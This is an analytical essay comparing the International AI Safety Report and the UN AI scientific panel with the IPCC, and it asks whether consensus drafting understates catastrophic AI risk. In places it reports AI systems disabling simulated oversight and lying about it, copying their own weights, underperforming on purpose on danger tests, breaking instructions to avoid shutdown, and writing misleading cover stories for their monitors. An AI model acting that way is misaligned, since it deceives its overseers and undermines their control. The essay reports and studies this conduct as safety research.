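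| Frequency | Every five to seven years | Roughly yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics |

Governments still influence the UN panel before the writing starts, because they set its scope. The General Assembly's resolution confines the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it leaves out autonomous weapons and any military side of chemical and biological misuse. The preliminary report also does not cover the risk that AI could help start or escalate a war. The panel discloses this limit only near the end of the report. No IPCC volume has a comparable exclusion for one of the main routes to catastrophe.

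The Safety Report has moved in the opposite direction. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. This leaves more room for catastrophic risks.

The two reports are not independent. Bengio leads both, at least two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and another helped write its earlier versions. The panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main points about risk. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

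AI also changes faster than the climate. In the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first Key Update between editions, Bengio writes that even one report a year is too slow. For example, the writing of the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, before the report was published. Bengio added a chair's note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. IPCC authors could not have added such a note, because they may correct only minor points after governments accept a report.

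### How dissent is recorded

The 2024 interim report had a section headed "Differing views" after its conclusion, next to a note from the chair. Neither full edition lists such a section in its contents. In 2025 the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and described the disputes in the body of the text.

Bengio and colleagues kept this method in 2026. On loss of control, for example, they report that some researchers consider human extinction plausible while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, and they cite papers on each side. This gives a minority view more room than a footnote would, but readers cannot tell how many contributors hold it.

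The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, and the panel does this for economics with forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. Its report gives no comparable range of opinion on catastrophic risks, although Bengio and colleagues had reported five months earlier that experts disagree greatly about loss of control. Either the panel's members agreed more than the wider field does, or they settled on wording that all of them could broadly accept.

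### Loss of control in three editions

The Safety Report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The term excludes ordinary failures of today's systems, such as a chatbot inventing a legal precedent.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reproduces a statement about how likely catastrophic outcomes are from the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The wording of that statement has changed from one edition of the report to the next.

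| Edition | Systems of the time | Expert opinion on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | The risk "could emerge" as capabilities advance | Researchers debate it |
| January 2025 | Broad consensus that they lack the necessary capabilities | Within several years: implausible to some, likely to others, and to a third group modestly likely but severe enough to matter |
| February 2026 | They lack the capabilities but show early signs of them | Implausible to some, likely enough to others to merit attention |

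The 2025 report's key points on loss of control separately mentioned experts who considered it "likely to occur", and referred to "the next several years". The 2026 key points do neither. The writers may only have been shortening the passage, but they also found that over the same year AI models had become better at planning, at recognising when someone was testing them and at exploiting loopholes in the tests. The statement about likelihood therefore became vaguer as the evidence became more worrying. Something similar happened to the IPCC's sea level projections between 2001 and 2007, when the top of the range fell while parts of West Antarctica were losing ice faster. In that case, researchers could find out why by interviewing the authors and reading the drafts.

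The most serious outcome in the 2026 report is easy to miss. The key points at the start of the chapter on loss of control, more than 70 pages into the report, state that some experts take seriously the possibility that humanity could be marginalised or go extinct. The executive summary defines loss of control and explains that current systems cannot cause it but are improving in relevant areas. It does not mention extinction or the disagreement among experts, so a minister who reads only the summary would not learn how bad some researchers think the outcome could be.

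### What would have to happen

Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control would require an AI system with the capabilities to undermine human oversight, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

The evidence on capabilities comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one experiment, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). In others, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions, so these tests may miss abilities if models fail them on purpose.

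At the time, the models still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Loss of control would require several of these abilities in sequence over a long period. At the end of 2025, AI agents succeeded about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert half an hour, and the length of task they could complete at that rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. The United Nations report of July 2026 gives a doubling time of four to seven months, so any reassurance from agents being limited to short tasks was already weakening.

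An AI system could have a harmful tendency because someone built it in or because training produced a goal that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nothing in its training had revealed the difference. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot yet fully predict or control what a model learns.

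The third condition depends on human choices. An agent with access to a power grid or a cloud computing platform could do far more damage than one that answers customers' questions. Competition may tempt companies to give agents more access and permissions than is safe.

Like an IPCC storyline, the account lists the steps to an outcome without giving their probabilities, but it is less complete. The IPCC's sea level storyline goes from warm water under particular glaciers to nearly 2 metres of sea level rise by 2100. Bengio and colleagues list what a dangerous system would need, but they do not follow one such system from its first undetected misbehaviour to the harm it causes. They acknowledge the lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence.

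### Four scenarios for 2030

The 2026 Safety Report contains explicit scenarios developed by the OECD, but they cover how capable AI will become, not what damage it will do.

| Progress | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Useful assistants that can carry out longer tasks on a computer | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
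| Continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks | Computer chips doubling in power about every two years |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | The rapid improvement of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but give none of them a probability. As with the chance of 4 °C of warming, calculating an overall chance of catastrophe would require both the probability of each scenario and the chance of catastrophe within it. The IPCC gives the chance of warming within a scenario but not the probability of the scenario itself. The Safety Report gives neither kind of probability for catastrophe. The two AI reports also have no table of likelihood terms like the IPCC's, so "may" and "plausible" do not correspond to any range of probabilities.

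The 2026 edition gives numbers only for the speed of progress. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%.

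Another forecast has already proved too low. Experts thought there was an even chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The United Nations report puts the best score at 88% in 2026, on a set that includes harder problems. AI passed the 2030 mark about four years early. One missed forecast does not establish a bias, and mathematical skill is not a measure of danger. But a planner who relied on this forecast would have badly overestimated the time available to prepare.

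The panel also found that improvement had not slowed and might be accelerating. The stalled and slow scenarios therefore seem less likely than when the OECD wrote them, although progress could still falter before 2030.

### Biological and cyber misuse

The Safety Report has more measurements on biological weapons than on loss of control, but they measure knowledge rather than danger. Bengio and colleagues report that one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. A person who wants to make a weapon must still obtain equipment and materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle this remains.

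The best evidence on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that AI systems without safeguards helped substantially with tasks chosen to resemble steps towards a biological weapon. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes because working on an actual weapon could break national security laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons. Some of the relevant information is also secret. Part of the vagueness about this danger is deliberate and sensible, because a detailed public account of a biological attack might help someone carry it out, whereas publishing a worst case for an ice sheet doesn't make it more likely.

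The Safety Report's executive summary notes that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models as a precaution. Anthropic and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that their models had crossed the danger threshold, but could not rule it out. The IPCC similarly states that ice-sheet collapse "cannot be ruled out", but in the AI case the companies acted on the possibility.

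Specialised biological AI tools have much weaker safeguards. One survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source, so anyone could download and alter them.

The UN panel gives the subject far less space. Its executive summary lists "biotechnology" among possible malicious uses, between disinformation and financial manipulation. The panel includes deliberately created pandemics among the gaps in the evidence, writing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered agents but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Neither report estimates how likely such an attack is or how many people it might kill.

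Both reports cover cyberattacks in much more detail, because these are already happening. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025, describe an intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people made the critical decisions. They knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. They could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

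By July 2026 the UN panel had stronger examples. Within weeks of testing, new models had found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The models' developers kept them from the public and gave them to selected organisations for defence.

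These cases show that the capability exists and that defenders can use it first, but not how much damage an attack on a power grid or a payment system would do. Like the crop yield studies that Kemp and colleagues found insufficient, they don't cover how one failure might spread to others.

### What the UN panel found about guarantees

The UN panel's main statement on catastrophe is in its executive summary, after a paragraph on present harms such as sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks. The panel writes that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its example is malicious use by people without expertise, and it then discusses control.

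The United Nations panel writes, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It adds that cases of agents violating instructions are accumulating, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. People have summed up the panel's message as a warning that no one can guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The quoted sentence is the closest one in the report, and it covers only whether agents follow instructions. An agent can violate instructions without causing a catastrophe, for example by deleting the wrong files, and a person could use a fully obedient agent to cause one.

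The broader version is also true, but it conveys little about the size of the risk, because the lack of a guarantee is compatible with a chance of one in a million or one in two. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will not crash either, but aviation has long records of failures and independent inspectors. According to the panel, AI lacks standardised, independent testing of that kind, so assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel also writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. That finding is more useful than the missing guarantee because it identifies something that researchers and governments could supply.

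The UN panel uses "loss of control" more loosely than the Safety Report does. It writes that the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows significantly as systems gain more agency, and that current oversight cannot manage this adequately. It does not say whether people could switch off such an agent after an hour or could never stop it. It also leaves out the Safety Report's points that current systems lack the capabilities for an irreversible loss of control and that some experts fear human extinction.

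In its executive summary, the UN panel uses the word "catastrophic" without defining it. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control carefully in theirs, but don't mention its worst consequence until a later chapter.

### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies say that advising governments is difficult because of what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

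An invented case shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a safety rule costs 10 and prevents a disaster that would cost 100. Nobody knows whether the danger is real. If it is, conclusive evidence will eventually appear, but the disaster may happen first. A government that acts now pays 10 in any case. If the probability that the danger is real is p, and the chance that a real disaster comes before the evidence is q, the expected cost of waiting is

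p × [100q + 10(1 − q)]

Acting now is cheaper when this exceeds 10.

| Chance that a real disaster comes before the evidence (q) | Act now if the danger is more probable than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

If evidence usually arrives before the disaster, a government can wait unless the danger is more likely than not. But a chance of little more than one in ten justifies acting if the disaster would probably come first.

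The calculation assumes that the early rule works. Suppose instead that a rule written on thin evidence prevents only half of such disasters and governments cannot replace it in time, whereas a later rule would work fully. Acting now would then cost 10 + 50p. If the disaster has an even chance of coming before the later rule, waiting costs less however probable the danger is. If that chance is 90%, acting now costs less once the danger is more probable than about 24%. The possibility that early measures will be ineffective is therefore a serious objection to acting early.

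Independent testing and incident reporting can also make the dilemma less severe, because they provide evidence sooner, which lowers q. The UN panel recommends no particular policy, but it includes both among the responses it describes. It calls the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable".

In its executive summary, the panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting than Bengio and colleagues do. It writes that by the time governments have the evidence they need, it may be too late to decide. Guterres went further at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel could not have given that advice, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

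## Whether consensus procedure makes AI reports understate catastrophe

Critics have blamed muted climate assessments on scientists' restraint, their fear of raising false alarms, the need for agreement, pressure from governments, and reliance on published evidence, which is out of date by the time it is assessed. This delay clearly affects the two AI reports, and it matters more there than in climate science. The other factors look weaker in the AI reports, and some may even favour alarm.

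### Restraint and the fear of false alarms

Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists risk losing their peers' respect if they predict disaster. In AI, by contrast, leading researchers, including Bengio, who leads both reports, have warned publicly that the technology could cause human extinction.

Some communities may even reward alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that people in the AI safety community use a high "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, to show commitment to the cause. They also think that AI research attracts people who believe the technology can transform the world, and who can therefore easily imagine it doing so in terrible ways. Both ideas are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not measure either effect.

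Scientists are embarrassed by a false alarm only if others can tell that it was false. NASA's ozone warning concerned a particular spring, so critics could attack it within weeks. Neither AI report gives a date or a probability for a catastrophe, which protects the writers from that embarrassment but not from complaints about tone. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Irish representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel published a brief dissent from the 2024 interim edition, calling its general tone "excessively negative". The dissent is evidence that the writers faced pressure to use milder language, but not that they gave in to it.

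Numerical forecasts raise a different concern, which is that scoring may inflate them. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 1% to an event that does not happen loses only about 0.01 points, while one who gives 0% to an event that does happen loses infinitely many. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of their range. More precisely, the rule rewards reporting the average of the range. If someone thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the average is about 0.5%, which is close to the high end. Since 0.5% is the right number to report in that case, a high estimate is not by itself a sign of inflation.

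### The need to agree

The British government gave the Safety Report's chair full editorial control, as Pouget and colleagues note, so the writers do not have to negotiate every sentence. The chair could keep an alarming passage that most contributors disliked, or remove one that most of them wanted. The UN panel's 40 members, by contrast, need broad consensus.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. A committee that published only the overlap between these ranges would report 0.25% to 1%, which excludes the AI experts' median of 3%.

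The estimates of more extreme camps do not overlap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people discussed their disagreement about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. People that far apart can hardly agree on a joint estimate. They can leave the number out, or describe the camps in words, as the Safety Report's writers do for loss of control.

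Climate scientists disagree about ice sheets too, but they can argue using a shared set of physical equations. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, points out that AI research has no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting. Expert estimates of when AI will reach a given level of performance can differ by decades or even centuries. Sherwood and colleagues could defend an upper limit on climate sensitivity by listing what would have to be true for it to be higher, but an AI expert who puts the risk at 5% has no comparable way to persuade a colleague who puts it at 0.1%.

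### Governments and companies

Under the IPCC's model, governments may influence what a Summary for Policymakers emphasises or softens, a drawback that Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) identify in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*. The UN panel avoids this drawback because governments can limit what it studies but cannot edit its text. Pouget and colleagues think political dilution is a particular danger when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Neither AI report assigns likelihoods to catastrophe, so governments had none to dilute.

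Companies may have more influence than governments because they control much of the evidence. They can keep data out of a report by not sharing it with the writers, without having to object to the text. According to the OECD essay, industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, compared with 15 from universities. By 2022, more than 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry. A review of the major developers found that they published almost nothing about their systems' effects.

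### Evidence that arrives late or never

Pouget and colleagues write that the interim Safety Report relied on "high-quality" published sources and had no way to use classified or proprietary information. Its writers did accept work that had not been peer reviewed, which saves months, and months matter a great deal in AI.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The 2026 Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025. If it remains the current edition until February 2027, its evidence will be 14 months old. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same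 pace, it will have grown about fifteenfold in those 14 months, while the world will have warmed by roughly 0.03 °C. Short updates between editions reduce the delay, but they cannot include what companies keep secret.

Outside experts with special access face limits too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. An international report could cite that figure, but its writers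 could not check most of the reasons for it.

Evidence that arrives too late to be included can make a report understate the risk, even if every author is willing to state alarming conclusions. It could also make a report overstate the risk, if developers had found better safeguards but not yet published them.

### Who becomes an author

An expert who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy may not volunteer for a report on AI safety. Such self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard discussion of the subject, the median audience member surveyed put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but the paper attributes much of the gap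 to who chose to attend.

Writing a chapter is a bigger commitment than attending a talk, and more than 100 people contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, so its writers may be more representative of the wider field, but nobody can tell without surveying them. Selection also makes the chair's discretion more important. A worried chair could correct for other people's caution, or could add to a bias that worried contributors had already introduced.

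### What experts say individually

If drafting softens the reports, experts' own estimates should look more alarming than the published text. Several groups have collected such estimates.

| Who answered | Number of people | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Part of a group of 169 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half 0.25–12% |
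| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Part of the same 169 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half about 0–1% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | From a panel of 339 in 2025 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% | Median only |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same panel | The same | 10% | Median only |

The 2026 figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in May and June. "Slow" means that AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

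In the 2023 survey, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. A planner who thought every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, since it is the average of their probabilities. The median doesn't show how high the minority's answers were, much as a "likely" range leaves out the tail. But people who answer 50% or 90% without much thought can easily raise the mean.

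Superforecasters' and subject experts' median estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, and their track records do not show which group to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the tournament's forecasts with events on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

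Estimates of the danger also depend heavily on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts expected such an event to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, defined as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A single hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so both definitions include events far smaller than the death of 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 million people.

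The UN panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes" without defining them, so a reader could have in mind an outcome that experts consider more likely than not by 2050, or one to which they give a few per cent by 2100. The Safety Report's wording on loss of control is consistent with every row of the table. Neither report contradicts the surveys, but both leave out how large the experts' estimates are, which would leave a reader who assumed a one-in-a-million chance too complacent and one who assumed even odds too frightened.

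None of these surveys collected the report authors' own estimates before drafting began, so they cannot show whether drafting made those estimates milder.

### Progress since the 2025 and 2026 editions

Predictions about capabilities are easier to check. The first full Safety Report was partly out of date when it was published, and the 2026 edition soon fell behind too. It put the length of software tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time at half an hour at the end of 2025, doubling every seven months. That trend implied about 45 minutes by early May 2026, but METR's figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

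Part of that jump may come from changes in the test. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that METR added longer tasks in 2026 and removed flawed ones. It estimates progress at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since doubling every 3.6 months is also about tenfold growth a year.

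The horizon for 50% success followed a similar pattern. It was about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of seven months would have put it at about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In the Safety Report's scenario of continued progress, AI completes many month-long professional tasks by 2030. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass a working month of 160 hours in the second half of 2027.

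That would still be a narrower achievement than the scenario describes, because much professional work has no checkable answer. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the broader testing.

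Individual forecasters have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted in spring 2026 that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Mythos almost reached that figure before the survey closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Spread evenly over fifteen years, the experts' 60% would have put the chance of success in the first year at about 4%.

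These forecasters answered separately, and no committee toned down their numbers, but they still expected too little. This suggests that a consensus procedure isn't needed to explain the low expectations in the Safety Report. People may find it hard to believe that growth this fast will continue.

This comparison tests central expectations about AI capability and cannot test the tail risk of harm. A model that writes software for 27 hours may be easy or very hard to control. The two are connected, though, because experts in the 2026 survey put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Suppose a planner considers only those two cases and gives rapid progress a 10% chance. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 2.8%. If faster progress persuades the planner to raise the chance of rapid progress to 40%, the overall chance of catastrophe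 rises to 5.2%. Correcting an error about the pace of AI can therefore nearly double the estimated tail risk, even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous rapid or slow progress would be.

### What company staff say in private

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

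In February the Safety Report found that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for an irreversible loss of control. The employees' fears sound much worse, but they concern newer models that the report could not have covered. The private and public accounts are closer where they cover the same subject. Mills's sources said that researchers had no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and the UN panel had already written in July that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking.

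Some of the worries were public. Anthropic's head of alignment (making AI do what people intend) had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised a proposal for industry-wide limits. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

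People who speak to a reporter about safety are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so Mills's sources cannot show what a typical employee thinks. The article is good evidence that a report based on public models can miss dangers visible inside companies. But Mills's sources did not write the international reports, and the article gives no sign that the people who did wrote less than they believed.

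### Whether anyone should give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to any use of human extinction probabilities in policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids by estimating the frequency of large impacts from that of small ones, but AI risk depends on future technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, but judgments differ by a factor of 100 or more.

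They also doubt that a good record makes a forecaster trustworthy about rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. If both forecast the same events, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still more than anyone makes.

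Their conclusion is partly about democracy. They argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models owes the people who would have benefited a better reason than a guess about the risk. They also think these guesses are probably too high, because people worried about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events can be useful for policy. The reply is a good one because a government that ignores a danger also acts on a guess, namely that the danger is small. If a guess is published, others can at least challenge it. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single figure can make a guess seem more authoritative than it should, and their argument supports the Safety Report's decision not to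 print one.

Other writers think the danger is far greater than either report suggests. Mowshowitz, who comments on AI developments, thinks that if AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly, it will probably kill everyone, though he allows that it may go well. Both reports badly understate the danger by his standard, though the first overstated it by the Irish representative's. Without an agreed estimate to compare the reports with, neither complaint shows that they are biased.

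### Proposals for future reports

Published dissents, like the Irish one, would let readers see what the main text left out. They work best when they concern a particular finding, because a complaint about tone is hard to check. A dissent from one person also does not show how many others agree.

Asking authors for probabilities would show how many hold each view. The expert surveys used for ice sheets, which weight experts by how well they answer test questions, could help. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to these surveys too, because experts who answer test questions about today's AI well may not be good at predicting an unprecedented disaster.

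Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not, and treating whatever remains as ignorance. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, but as many as four could. A single estimate of one in three, based on the sides you have seen, hides that range.

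An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence, with 25% pointing towards disaster and 75% against. Another might give the same chance with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The ratio is the same, but the second expert mostly doesn't know. Reporting all three numbers would make the AI reports more informative than writing "some experts" and "others". But experts would still have to invent the numbers, and a minister may not know how to use a figure of 99.6% ignorance.

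Writing a scenario doesn't require inventing probabilities. Pouget and colleagues think independent scientists could write scenarios more freely than a group that included governments. A scenario could give the step-by-step account of loss of control that the Safety Report lacks. But readers may mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast, as many did with RCP8.5, and a detailed account of a biological attack could help an attacker.

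Pouget and colleagues' main proposal is to separate science from politics by producing two reports. Independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year, while governments and scientists would write a broader UN report together over several years. The first would be fast and could discuss extreme risks, and the second would have governments' support. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the political report would be slow and could be diluted. If the two reports were too closely linked, pressure to make their findings match could also compromise the independent one.

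The UN chose an independent panel instead. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel might say less about AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The UN panel's brief treatment of biological weapons fits the first part of that warning. Bengio leads both efforts, so they are also less separate than Pouget and colleagues wanted.

They also suggest that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from companies, then combine and anonymize it for publication. This would address the late arrival of evidence, which is the best-supported of the problems. METR, for example, saw evidence at Anthropic that the public could not, and disclosed when redactions affected its findings, but the company still decided what to remove. Report writers who received only the conclusions would have to trust the intermediary's judgment.
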